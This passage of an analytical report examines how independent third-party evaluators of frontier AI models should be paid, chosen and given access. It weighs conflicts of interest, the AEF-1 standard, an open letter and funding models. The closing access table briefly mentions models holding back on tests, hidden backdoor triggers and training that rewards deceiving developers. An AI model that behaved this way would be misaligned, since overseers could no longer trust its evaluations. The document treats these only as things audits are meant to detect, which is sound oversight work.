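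AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time. Adan and colleagues point out that it assumes the evaluator already has enough access for the evaluation to be worth judging, and that it leaves open whether the evaluator could return for the next model. They studied 12 African evaluation projects and the roles of ten government institutes in three joint tests. Evaluators who designed the tests while somebody else controlled the computing power, data, funding or model access never had more than partial independence. This follows partly from the scoring, which counts evaluators as fully independent only if they can continue without a provider's permission. The concern still applies to frontier AI, where a group can satisfy every item on the checklist and the developer can still hire somebody else for the next evaluation.

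### The open letter

Six days after Amodei and Altman promised employee-like access, the Forum published an open letter on how to provide it. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) applies only to embedded evaluators and has five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent. No frontier AI company owns or governs them or has other significant business with them, and no payment depends on their findings. They keep full editorial control, and they disclose and mitigate potential conflicts.
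2. Companies embed several organisations with expertise in different risks, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They can go straight to the company's board and can publish their evidence. The company has a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.
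4. Companies don't retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. This covers lawsuits, and evaluators need funding that they can expect to survive a bad report.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. They can talk candidly to relevant staff, one to one.

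More than 100 people had signed the letter by the time the Forum posted it, and Transluce later counted over 200. The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Daniel Kokotajlo, who disagree considerably about how dangerous AI is and how soon the dangers might arrive, so the letter's support is not limited to one camp. But they also include the heads of Transluce, Vals AI, FAR.AI and other groups that would get more work, money and access if companies accepted the conditions. Everyone signed in a personal capacity.

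Most of the conditions are duties of the developer. An auditor can't give itself a company laptop or stop a company from suing it, but it can turn down an engagement that doesn't meet the conditions, or accept it and tell readers which ones weren't met. SecureBio does the latter when it believes its access was too limited to assess something properly. The auditor therefore has a smaller duty, to be honest about any conditions the developer didn't meet.

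The letter is also much stricter than AEF-1, which the same organisation had published nine months earlier. Under AEF-1, disclosure is enough for many of an evaluator's ties, whereas the letter rules out "other significant commercial business" with frontier companies. Under that wording, Faculty would probably not qualify to work inside Anthropic because of Accenture's business promoting Anthropic's tools. The letter raises the minimum access from open-ended querying to whatever a senior risk employee can see.

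Both documents have "minimum" in the title, but the minimum seems to depend on what the auditor is trying to find out. That is a better explanation for the difference between them than the first minimum being too low. To learn whether a model can help someone break into a computer, an evaluator needs to query the model at length. To learn whether training rewarded the model for deceiving its developer, the evaluator needs the training records, which no amount of querying can replace. A sensible minimum for access therefore has to be set for a specific question.

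Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, proposes that the developer make specific safety claims and that the evaluator try to verify or falsify them. Apollo calls its principles "a minimal starting point" and warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions. A duty to ensure that influence would fail the removal test, since an outsider can learn from a report even if the developer ignores it. Lack of influence is still a serious concern for anyone who hopes that audits will change what developers do.

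### What governments have asked for

The EU has done the most to define who counts as an auditor. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and mitigate those risks, and a Code of Practice gives outside evaluators a role in this. The AI Office wants a system for scoring the evaluators. It presented a proposal at a workshop with experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026, and published a report on the workshop in October.

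The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes criteria for qualification and independence. Evaluators should have expertise in the relevant domain and the skills to evaluate systemic risks, and they should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The participants were mostly positive but had questions and concerns, and some suggested changes to how the AI Office would score financial and management independence. The AI Office says its views may change.

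Skill can't make up for a lack of independence, so averaging an evaluator's scores for the two could be misleading. If each criterion is scored from 0 to 1, an evaluator with 0.9 for qualification and 0.1 for independence averages 0.5, the same as an evaluator with 0.5 for both. But if the scores matched d and r, the chances of detecting a serious defect and of reporting it, the first evaluator would expose 9% of serious defects and the second 25%. The AI Office could avoid this problem by setting a separate pass mark for each criterion.

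The AI Office picked its participants partly for their experience evaluating general-purpose models, so some of the people advising on who should qualify presumably hope to qualify themselves. They probably know best what the work requires, but they also have a reason to prefer a standard that newcomers would struggle to meet. Their support for a competence requirement is therefore weaker evidence that one is needed.

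The EU has considered access terms close to the letter's, but for the Commission's own evaluations. Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, commented on a draft about these evaluations from that spring. The AI Act mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The draft specified these as model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), the infrastructure that hosts the model, inspection of the system's state, and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. A regulator doesn't have to accept less access in order to be invited, so the draft suggests what an evaluator would ask for without the participation condition.

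The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members are nine national governments and the EU, has also worked on methods. In July 2026 it published its first best-practice document, on automated tests of language models. The document does not cover red-teaming (people trying to make a model misbehave), tests of AI agents, or the interpretation of results. UK AISI says the aim is to make evaluations easier to compare, which concerns competence more than independence. The members have also discussed how much evaluators should publish, since openness about methods can help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. UK AISI describes this as an open question.

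### What developers have accepted

The developers started from a more guarded position. In August 2025, their industry body published a report on how member firms use third-party assessments "where appropriate", alongside internal teams that first assess a model's capabilities and then the measures against misuse (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). Outsiders can confirm the internal findings, make the methods more robust, or supply expertise that the company lacks. These are good reasons to hire an outsider, but a company could get all three benefits from a consultant whose report it keeps private.

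By September 2026 developers were promising more. In the White House Accord, six companies pledged to use outside auditors, though NPR found that evaluators still had no uniform rules. OpenAI published its own principles for third-party assessments that month. The agreements that followed are better evidence than these promises of what developers will accept, because developers have to give something up in an agreement. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, for instance, adopts the claim-testing design Apollo proposed in September and limits OpenAI's power over redactions.

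The table compares the terms by duty. An empty cell doesn't mean that a group opposes the duty.

| Duty | AEF-1 | Open letter | Governments | Developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independence | No control by the developer; other conflicts disclosed | No ownership, other significant business or pay that depends on findings | EU: no managerial, financial or operational influence | Accord: an "independent" auditor or evaluator |
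| Access | Open-ended queries at least; enough time and computing power | Equal to senior risk staff, except for customer and third-party data | EU draft: employee-level, for the Commission's own evaluations | OpenAI: may withhold for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. Anthropic: METR close to employee level, without customer data |
| Publication | Open methods and results | Findings, evidence and terms; direct line to the board | Network: how much to share is an open question | OpenAI: no redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Anthropic: approval needed only in the lowest tier |
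| Confidentiality | Sensitive information protected | Time-limited redaction on five grounds | | OpenAI: limits on publishing what employees say |
| Competence | | Deep technical expertise; several evaluators | EU: domain expertise and evaluation skills. Network: methods for automated tests | Frontier Model Forum: outside expertise to supplement the company's own |
| Retaliation | | No retaliatory lawsuits; secure funding | | |

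Everyone in the table wants the auditor to be independent in some sense. Evaluators and developers also agree that real secrets should stay confidential, and the letter's exception for customer data matches a limit that Anthropic placed on METR. More surprisingly, they agree that a finding should not be cut because it is embarrassing. SecureBio insists on this, embarrassment is not among the letter's five grounds for redaction, and OpenAI accepted this principle in its terms with Apollo.

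Protection from retaliation, a direct line to the board and the demand for several evaluators at once appear only in the letter. The developers' distinctive terms let them decide when an assessment is appropriate and what to withhold. OpenAI also decides whom the auditor may talk to, which conflicts directly with the letter's call for candid one-to-one conversations.

### How much agreement proves

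A group's support for a term is good evidence that audits need it only if the group would otherwise have had a reason to refuse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a duty has a 50% chance of being necessary. If evaluators would ask for it 90% of the time when it was necessary and 70% of the time when it was merely good for them, their request raises that chance to only 56%. If the duty is burdensome for developers, and they would accept it 60% of the time when audits couldn't work without it and 15% of the time otherwise, their acceptance raises the chance from 50% to 80%. The results differ because developers have more to lose from the duty than evaluators do.

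By this standard, the ban on redacting unfavourable findings has the best support. Developers would like to be able to redact them, and most likely accept the ban because nobody would believe the report otherwise (the credibility condition). Confidentiality has similar support from evaluators, who would find it easier to publish everything but accept limits because developers wouldn't let them in without any (the participation condition).

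Public pressure could also explain OpenAI's concession, which came after a summer of incidents and a public promise. This explanation doesn't undermine the point much, because people were pressing for credible audits and got a concession about who controls the findings.

Agreement that auditors should be "independent" proves little, because the word is vague. A developer can promise an independent auditor without committing to much if it also decides what the word means. AEF-1 allows some commercial ties that the letter forbids, and the AI Office is still working out how to score financial independence. They share a narrower requirement, that the company under audit shouldn't control the auditor.

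The evaluators' agreement is weaker evidence than the number of organisations suggests. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) counts twelve members of the Forum and finds that many of them share funders and people. For example, a METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman regards fears of AI destroying humanity as a crank view and has little sympathy for these groups, but these ties would make their judgements less independent of each other even if they all acted in good faith.

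Disagreement is harder to interpret. Developers might leave out protection from retaliation because audits work well enough without it, or because it would take away their most useful means of pressure on auditors. If the second reason is right, a duty can be necessary and still never appear in a developer's terms, and only the removal test can then show that it is necessary.

Finally, the relying party takes no part in negotiations between an auditor and a developer. The auditor and developer have opposed interests over access and redaction, but on other matters they may both prefer something that is bad for readers. A narrow scope means less work for the auditor and less exposure for the developer, and private contract terms spare both of them awkward questions. If every developer and evaluator agreed to keep their contracts secret, that would not show whether audits need the secrecy, and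 it would make the letter's demand that evaluators disclose the terms of their access more important.

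## Independence from the audited company

Evaluators, developers and governments all want auditors to be independent, but they clearly agree only that the audited company must not control the auditor. An auditor that meets this requirement can still have strong reasons to please the company. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations*, which gives a US government agency's views on checking AI systems, warns that companies may be more lenient than outsiders when they evaluate themselves. Outside auditors may also be lenient if they hope to work for the company in the future.

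Independence has at least six parts, and each can fail while the others hold:

- Ownership and control. A developer with enough seats on an auditor's board could dismiss a chief executive who published an awkward report.
- Payment. An auditor that no developer owns may still get most of its income from one.
- Other business. The audit fee may be trivial next to what the auditor's parent company earns by selling the developer's products.
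- Selection. A developer that chooses its auditor can choose a lenient or unskilled one, even if somebody else pays.
- Staff ties and job prospects. An auditor with no corporate ties may employ someone who holds the developer's shares or wants a job there.
- Future access. An auditor that takes no money still needs the developer to let it in next time.

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out that assessors may come to rely on repeat contracts from one company, and that staff who used to work for a developer may hold shares they can't sell for some time. Their historical example is Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Enron didn't own Andersen or write its reports, but on their account Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable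 client.

Letting a developer choose its auditor can weaken the audit even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of a serious defect, and three auditors report everything they find, but one catches 90% of serious defects, another 60% and the last 30%. If the developer picks the weakest auditor, a clean report lowers the chance of a serious defect to only 14.9%. If someone else picks the auditor at random, a clean report lowers it to 9.1%.

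### Independence in fact and in appearance

Auditors are independent in fact if their ties to the audited company don't change what they look for or what they report. They are independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew about those ties would believe they were independent in fact. In terms of DeAngelo's definition of audit quality, independence in fact affects the chance that an auditor reports a problem it has found, and independence in appearance affects readers' estimate of that chance.

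Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, staff write down the full details of a potential conflict and ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have materially less trust in the assessment if METR published those details. This test is demanding because it assumes the reader knows everything about the conflict. Its weakness is that METR's own staff apply it, and people tend to worry less about their own ties than outsiders do.

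An audit is much less useful if readers doubt the auditor's independence, even when the auditor is independent. Suppose one in five systems has a serious defect, and an auditor catches 80% of these defects and reports all it catches, but readers think it reports only a quarter of them. After a clean report, readers put the risk of a serious defect at 16.7% when it is really 4.8%. A hospital that requires a risk below 10% would then reject a system that meets its requirement. The developer has given an outsider access to its secrets for little benefit, and will be less willing to do so again.

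An auditor's published findings give some evidence of whether it is independent in fact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out in the same month that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. As the Utah broadcaster KSL reported, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". These findings were awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown. They are limited evidence of METR's independence, however, because investors might be pleased to hear that the company is speeding up, and one of Anthropic's founders said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A finding that both hurt the share sale and contradicted the company's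 own view would be stronger evidence.

### Disclosing a conflict and removing it

Disclosure changes what readers believe about an auditor. It usually does much less to change what the auditor does.

Suppose a team would catch 80% of serious defects but reports only 60% of what it finds because its leader hopes for a job at the developer. After a clean report, the chance of a serious defect is 11.5%, but readers who don't know about the tie think it is 4.8%. If the team discloses the tie and readers correctly guess its effect, they arrive at 11.5%, and the hospital doesn't buy. Disclosure saves the hospital from a mistake, but the findings the team withheld are still missing from the report. Readers may also guess wrong. If they think the team still reports 90% of what it finds, they put the risk at 6.5%, and the hospital buys.

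In this example, taking the leader off the audit would recover missing findings as long as the rest of the team still catches more than 48% of serious defects. The field has few experts, and the person with the conflict may be the only one who understands a particular part of the system, so a rule that bars everyone with a tie to the audited company could make audits worse.

An auditor could limit a conflicted expert's role instead of excluding them. Bak-Coleman cites the rules of two American heart associations for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panellist with a relevant tie may join the discussion but can't vote on recommendations the tie affects. Under similar rules, a conflicted expert on an AI audit could run tests or explain a training method while colleagues decide what the report concludes. The expert could still steer the discussion, so this is less safe than leaving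 them out, but the audit loses less expertise.

Disclosures also need enough detail for readers to make a reasonable guess about an auditor's independence. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) make this point about the panel, which advises governments and doesn't audit anyone. The panel named its funders but didn't disclose the amounts, the split between money and in-kind help, any conditions on the funding, or its members' own interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that this isn't evidence that anyone has captured the panel. The same four items would be a reasonable standard for an auditor's disclosures, and few AI auditors seem to disclose all four.

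### The Gujarat experiment

The main causal evidence on auditor independence comes from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid the firms that audited them. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool, and had other people re-check some of their readings. Under this arrangement, auditors filed fewer false reports and plants polluted less.

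The fall in pollution matters more than the increase in honest reporting because it helped people outside the audit. The plants changed their behaviour once they could no longer count on a favourable report. The experiment also suggests that the false reporting was mostly a problem of incentives. Both groups of auditors came from the same profession, so a lack of skill can't easily explain why those whom the plants chose and paid filed more false reports.

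Because the researchers made the three changes together, the results can't show how much each contributed. Central payment might have caused most of the improvement, or it might have done little without the re-checks. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because someone can measure a plant's emissions again and check the auditor's figure, whereas a conclusion about whether a model might deceive its developer depends on judgement. I still expect the basic lesson to apply to AI, because an auditor whose client can replace it has the same reason to be lenient in both fields.

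Central payment would be the easiest of the three to copy, because it needs only a fund and somebody to run it, and it works as well with few auditors as with many.

Random assignment is harder in a field with only a handful of auditors. For questions about biological weapons, the list of qualified candidates might contain only SecureBio and one or two others. Developers would also want a veto, sometimes for good reasons, such as an auditor's poor security. But vetoes undo much of the benefit of random assignment. If one of three auditors is lenient, a random draw gives the developer a one in three chance of getting it. If the developer can reject the first draw and get a second from the other two, the chance rises to two in three. A developer should therefore have to give its reason for a veto, and the final report should mention the veto.

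Another team could re-check an audit by repeating a sample of the tests on the same version of the model and comparing results. Re-checks look the most promising, because they need only a few people and the developer can still choose its auditor. They deter a false report if the chance of a re-check, multiplied by what the auditor would lose if exposed, is greater than what it would gain. If one audit in five is re-checked, the loss must be more than five times the gain. That seems achievable when the auditor is a small non-profit whose main asset is its reputation.

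Interviews are difficult to re-check because employees who have answered a question once may be more guarded the next time. Evaluators in this field often know each other and share funders, so they may be slow to embarrass one another when re-checking each other's work. A government institute would be a better choice, although it would need its own access.

In September 2026, California's governor signed one law setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and another creating a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the state legislator behind both laws, pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate and that this can create a conflict of interest. A registry doesn't remove that conflict if developers can choose any evaluator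 on it, but someone other than the developer could use it to choose one.

### Four AI cases

METR has gone further than most auditors in refusing money. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't accept donations made by frontier companies' employees or at their direction. It does accept free use of the companies' models ("significant free tokens") for evaluations, research and engineering.

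An auditor can't test a model without using it, so free use for testing is part of access. Free use for METR's general research and engineering is more worrying because it is closer to a payment. METR would otherwise have to buy that use or do without it. METR's public summary of its funding doesn't include the value of its free tokens. METR would do better to publish that value each year for each company, and better still to pay the normal price for everything except the tests. Even then, it would depend on developers for future access, which it needs for its work more than it needs any one donor.

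Faculty's work for Anthropic raises more serious problems. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Faculty's owner, Accenture, directly for the work. It also reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. So Anthropic chose the auditor, pays for the audit, and runs a joint business with the auditor's parent company.

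The joint business is the hardest of these to fix. A pooled fund could take over the payments and the choice of auditor, but Accenture would still make money by helping its clients use Claude. A report that Claude was dangerous would hurt those sales even if Anthropic promised never to punish anyone for it. Accenture can reduce the conflict by keeping Faculty's auditors apart from the people who sell Claude and not letting sales affect the auditors' pay. It also has a reputation with other clients to protect. But outsiders can't see how well the separation works, so they have reason to give Faculty's favourable findings less weight than similar findings from METR. Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for funding evaluators are unsettled, and it has discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

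Goodfire's conflict of interest could instead bias it against OpenAI. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, well before OpenAI named Goodfire as an assessor. He notes that the public announcements don't say whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and it is unclear whether Anthropic still holds the stake. If it does, one of Goodfire's owners would benefit from bad news about OpenAI.

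The earlier calculations assumed that auditors never raise false alarms, but an auditor with a stake in a competitor might. Suppose 200 of 1,000 systems have a serious defect, and an auditor reports 160 of them. If it also wrongly gives bad reports to 160 of the 800 sound systems, a system with a bad report has only a 50% chance of having a defect, instead of 100%. A clean report is still nearly as reliable, since the chance of a defect rises only from 4.8% to 5.9%. So if Anthropic has any influence over Goodfire, readers have reason to discount Goodfire's criticism of OpenAI, but not its praise.

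This may not matter much in practice, because Goodfire is working mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The bigger risk is that secrets could reach a competitor. OpenAI gave Goodfire access anyway, which suggests it thought it could manage that risk.

The fourth case concerns a test, not a company audit. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI produces to test AI systems, and Epoch was late to disclose the funding. This information mattered to anyone comparing OpenAI's scores with its competitors' scores. The funding alone doesn't show that the test favoured OpenAI. But late disclosure can't help people who have already relied on the results, and it makes them wonder what else hasn't been disclosed. An auditor should therefore disclose its funding when it announces an engagement, and not wait for the final report.

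### Bak-Coleman's criticisms of AEF-1

In a blog post on 28 November 2026, Joe Bak-Coleman argued that the members of the AI Evaluator Forum are too close to the industry to count as independent. People involved in the Forum pointed him to the AEF-1 standard, and on 3 December he published a second post listing loopholes in it.

To show how bad he thinks the problem is, Bak-Coleman invents an evaluator called Andy, who co-founded an AI company with his sister. Andy gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluation group, with money from a charity belonging to their father, who has invested in the company. While Andy is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with new shares to replace the old ones. He writes a favourable report and takes the job. Bak-Coleman claims no specific question on AEF-1's checklist would reveal any of these conflicts.

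The checklist might not ask Andy about his sister, but AEF-1's general duty to disclose potential conflicts plainly requires him to mention her. Most of the alleged loopholes are gaps in what AEF-1 asks about by name, so it matters how well the general duty works when no question prompts people to think of a particular tie.

#### Recent jobs and job offers

AEF-1's question about staff who "simultaneously" work for the developer does not cover anyone who left the developer last month or has an offer to start there next month. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the journal PNAS, which counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

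Bak-Coleman's most striking example is METR's answer of "No" to that question while one of its evaluators was in job talks with Anthropic. The answer was accurate, and METR appears to have told its readers about the talks, since his source is the disclosures section of METR's own report. In this case the general duty to disclose brought out the job talks, which the checklist question missed. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) says METR staff contributed to AEF-1, so METR is well placed to get the question changed.

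The general duty seems to have worked less well elsewhere. Bak-Coleman says that a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and that the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention the earlier job. He also says that a co-author of Transluce's mental health evaluation, which covered OpenAI's GPT-4o, had consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion. Neither example shows that anyone softened a finding, but they suggest that people mostly disclose only what the form asks about. A form that asked about the last four years and any discussions about a job would catch all three cases.

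Disclosure also does not settle whether the METR evaluator should have kept working on the assessment. Someone waiting for a job offer has much more to gain from a favorable report than a former employee with no shares left, particularly if the offer includes shares in a company that is about to go public. Even if the evaluator behaved impeccably, METR would do better to have a rule that anyone in job talks with a developer stops working on the assessment of that developer, or at least takes no part in deciding its conclusion.

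#### Control by a competitor

The only company that AEF-1 bars from controlling an evaluator is the developer under evaluation. Bak-Coleman objects that OpenAI could therefore control a group that evaluates Anthropic, as long as the group disclosed any shares OpenAI held in it.

He is right about the wording he quotes. The Forum's open letter already closes the gap for embedded evaluators, and AEF-1 could adopt the same words with almost no difficulty, since few evaluators want a frontier company to control them. Control by a competitor is less dangerous than control by the audited company, because a competitor would push the evaluator towards false alarms, which the developer would have good reason to contest in public.

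#### Family, future access and donors

Bak-Coleman also accuses AEF-1 of a "soft spot" for family, friends and colleagues. In Andy's case, the shares belong to his sister and the charity to his father. Here too the general clause would cover both, but an evaluator might sincerely not think of a sibling's shares as a conflict, so a question about close relatives' interests would be worth adding. Friends and former colleagues are much harder to handle because the field is so small that almost everyone has worked with almost everyone else, and readers would learn very little from a list of every friendship.

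One criticism of AEF-1 is that it can't stop developers from using future access to influence current evaluations. This is true, but no standard for evaluators could do much about it. Only the developer or a law can guarantee that an evaluator will keep its access after a critical report. An evaluator can at least disclose how much of its work depends on the developer and whether it has been promised future access. The promise matters most, and the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in themselves worried about deterring developers from giving outsiders access.

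The broadest criticism concerns donors. Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators had names like "Cleaner Futures". He also says AEF-1 lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

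The comparison has some force, because METR's ban on donations, as METR describes it, covers frontier companies' employees but doesn't mention their investors. A donor with a large stake in Anthropic would lose money if METR's report caused the share sale to fail, and METR's staff might know that. Bak-Coleman expects his critics to reply that some of these billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. He answers that his point is about the structure and how the public sees it, whatever the intentions of the people involved. That is a fair answer about the appearance of independence, but actual independence depends a great deal on whether a donor still holds the shares. A donor whose charity would lose the money also has less reason to care than one who would lose it personally.

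He also thinks the evaluators' funders are too close to AI companies, which would make evaluators lenient. But he thinks the same community is far too worried about AI destroying humanity, which would make them alarmist. An evaluator could have both biases and be lenient about a company's everyday failings but alarmist about distant ones. It isn't obvious which way a reader should adjust a given finding, and this is another reason for evaluators to publish what their donors own, along with what they give.

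Bak-Coleman points out that medical and scientific bodies have long had conflict-of-interest policies, which already contain most of the questions that AEF-1 leaves out. This point is stronger than his scornful criticism of AEF-1's length, which matters little, and its references, about a third of which cite the authors' own work. Adding a few lines to the checklist could close most of the specific gaps he identifies. It would not resolve the problems of future access and donors' interests, which depend mainly on who pays for audits and who gives auditors access.

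### Who should pay

In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Brown University computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian says the problem, "as always, is money". Each of the main ways to fund auditors leaves some conflict of interest.

| Who pays | Example | Main conflict that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer | Anthropic pays for Faculty's work | The auditor could lose a client |
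| A fund that many developers pay into | Koivula and Tlaie's proposal | Developers could leave the fund or press for an easier standard |
| Donors | METR | Donors may own shares in developers or have strong views about AI |
| The state | UK AISI | A government may want its AI industry to succeed |

Payment from the developer is more defensible than it sounds. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that evaluators deserve fair pay, and that Apollo generally asks for the market price of its work until the field is mature enough for better mechanisms. Apollo refuses pay that depends on the outcome, as well as other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in the developer stays out of the evaluation. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, accepts no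 payment for other engagements, and states in each public report which arrangement applies.

These rules prevent a developer from buying a particular verdict, but they can't stop an auditor from wanting the next contract. This problem is worse for auditors with fewer clients. A firm that gets a tenth of its income from each of ten developers can afford to offend one of them, but a firm with two equal clients would lose half its income. Since there are only a few frontier developers, most specialised auditors will be closer to having two clients than ten. Working for customers other than frontier companies would make them less dependent on each developer.

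Koivula and Tlaie want developers to pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimated at the time to be roughly $10 million to $50 million for each top company. The top of that range is more than three times what METR received in contributions in 2024. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from the industry and civil society, and assessors would rotate off a company after a set period.

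Paying auditors from a central fund copies Gujarat's central payment and takes the choice of auditor away from the company. Fixing contributions as a share of spending also stops a company from cutting its payment after a bad report. But if membership is voluntary, the company can still leave, and that possibility may influence the fund's managers. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, could provide the initial money, which would give the companies a good deal of influence while the fund's rules are being written. Rotating auditors reduces their hope of repeat work, but a company with only three qualified auditors to choose from would soon return to the first, and each new team would have to learn complicated internal systems from scratch.

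Donations let an auditor operate without the developer's money. But donors have their own interests, and the funding is somewhat uncertain because a foundation can change its priorities for reasons unrelated to the quality of the audits. Having many unrelated donors reduces both problems. METR lists foundations, individuals, pooled funds and a British government institute among its supporters, and has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. I think this mix is better than any single source in the table, although it isn't clear how many auditors philanthropy could support on that scale.

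State funding removes the commercial conflicts but adds political ones. CNBC describes President Trump as unwilling to impede an industry that is driving the economy and the stock market, and an American government institute might find it hard to publish a report that would impede it. Governments can also interfere with a report's wording. Tucker and colleagues note that governments approve the summary of the UN climate panel's reports line by line.

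A public body can be independent of companies and still not be thorough. Raji and colleagues point out that the US standards institute NIST tested facial recognition systems for years without measuring how errors differed between demographic groups. NIST measured these differences in 2019, after an outside audit called Gender Shades, and found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely to be misidentified than white men. Raji and colleagues also found that public inspectors in other industries often lack the capacity to check everyone, and tend to act on complaints or rough estimates of risk.

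### Which parts pass the removal test

Staying free of the developer's control is clearly a minimum duty, since readers can't rely on a conclusion that the developer can rewrite. Even a developer that doesn't own the auditor can influence what readers learn by controlling publication. Raji and colleagues cite an audit of HireVue, which makes hiring software, as an example of how a company can manipulate a hired consultant's work when it manages the publication. The auditor must also refuse any payment that depends on its findings, since a developer could buy a favorable conclusion by offering a bonus for a clean report.

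If a competitor of the audited company controls the auditor, the test requires the auditor to disclose this but does not ban the arrangement. Readers can still learn from the report as long as they know who controls the auditor. For example, a clean report on OpenAI from an auditor controlled by Anthropic would be unusually convincing, because Anthropic would have an incentive to find fault. In a voluntary system, OpenAI would probably refuse to let such an auditor in, so a ban would be unnecessary.

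Ordinary payment by the developer doesn't make a report worthless, and neither does the developer's choice of auditor, as long as the auditor announces the engagement at the start. In the Gujarat experiment, audits became a good deal more honest when auditors were paid from a central fund, assigned by someone other than the audited company, and had their work re-checked. That is a strong reason to want central payment and outside selection, but they aren't minimum duties, and an auditor acting alone can't impose either.

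Other business with the audited company is harder to judge because its effect depends heavily on its size. A small, disclosed consulting contract leaves most of the report's value intact. When the auditor's parent company sells the product under audit, as Accenture does with Claude, a favourable conclusion adds little unless readers can check the evidence or another auditor without the tie reaches the same conclusion. In that case, the auditor should end the other business or decline to be the only source of assurance.

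Staff ties to the developer matter most for the people who decide the audit's conclusion. One engineer with a conflict of interest on a team of six reduces a report's value slightly, but a leader with one can undermine the whole report. At a minimum, nobody who holds shares in the developer or is negotiating for a job there should decide what the report says. Staff who used to work for the developer but have no remaining financial interest in it should disclose this, but need not be excluded.

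A minimum standard can't require auditors to remove the conflict of interest created by hoping for future access, because every voluntary auditor has it. If this conflict made reports worthless, voluntary audits would be pointless, but METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic's public risk report is some evidence that it doesn't. It still puts constant pressure on auditors to be lenient, which they can't remove themselves, and this is one of the better arguments for a law that guarantees access.

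Disclosure is also a minimum duty, because outsiders can't judge an auditor's ties if they don't know about them. The auditor has to disclose who pays it and how much, what it receives in kind, what other business it does with developers, who chose it, and what its staff and major donors stand to gain. Some donors will dislike disclosing their interests, and an auditor that can't get the information should say so in its report.

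## Access to systems, records and staff

Even an independent auditor can't report a defect it had no chance of seeing. But access takes up the developer's staff time and risks leaks, so it matters which claims need deep access.

### From the public product to the company's offices

The table lists six kinds of access, from shallowest to deepest. For each, it gives a claim that an auditor can't properly check with shallower access.

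| Access | Claim it helps to check | Why shallower access isn't enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public product | The product on sale refuses to help with a particular dangerous task | The auditor has only the developer's description |
| Model without safeguards | The model itself lacks a dangerous skill | A filter may be hiding the skill |
| Reasoning traces | A low score reflects the model's real ability | A weak model and one that is holding back can give the same answers |
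| Weights and internals | The model has no backdoor, a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour | Queries would have to hit on the trigger by luck |
| Training records | Training did not reward the model for deceiving its developer | The weights are the result of training, not a record of what it rewarded |
| Staff and premises | Managers followed the release procedure in practice | A signed form doesn't reveal whether anyone read the test results |

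An auditor who can test only the public product may not find a danger until it has begun to cause harm. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that limits on customers' use can leave evaluators with too few results for reliable statistics. To learn what a model can do without its safeguards, evaluators can test a "helpful-only" version, which the developer hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests. They can also switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. They still need to test the ordinary version to support claims about what customers can do.

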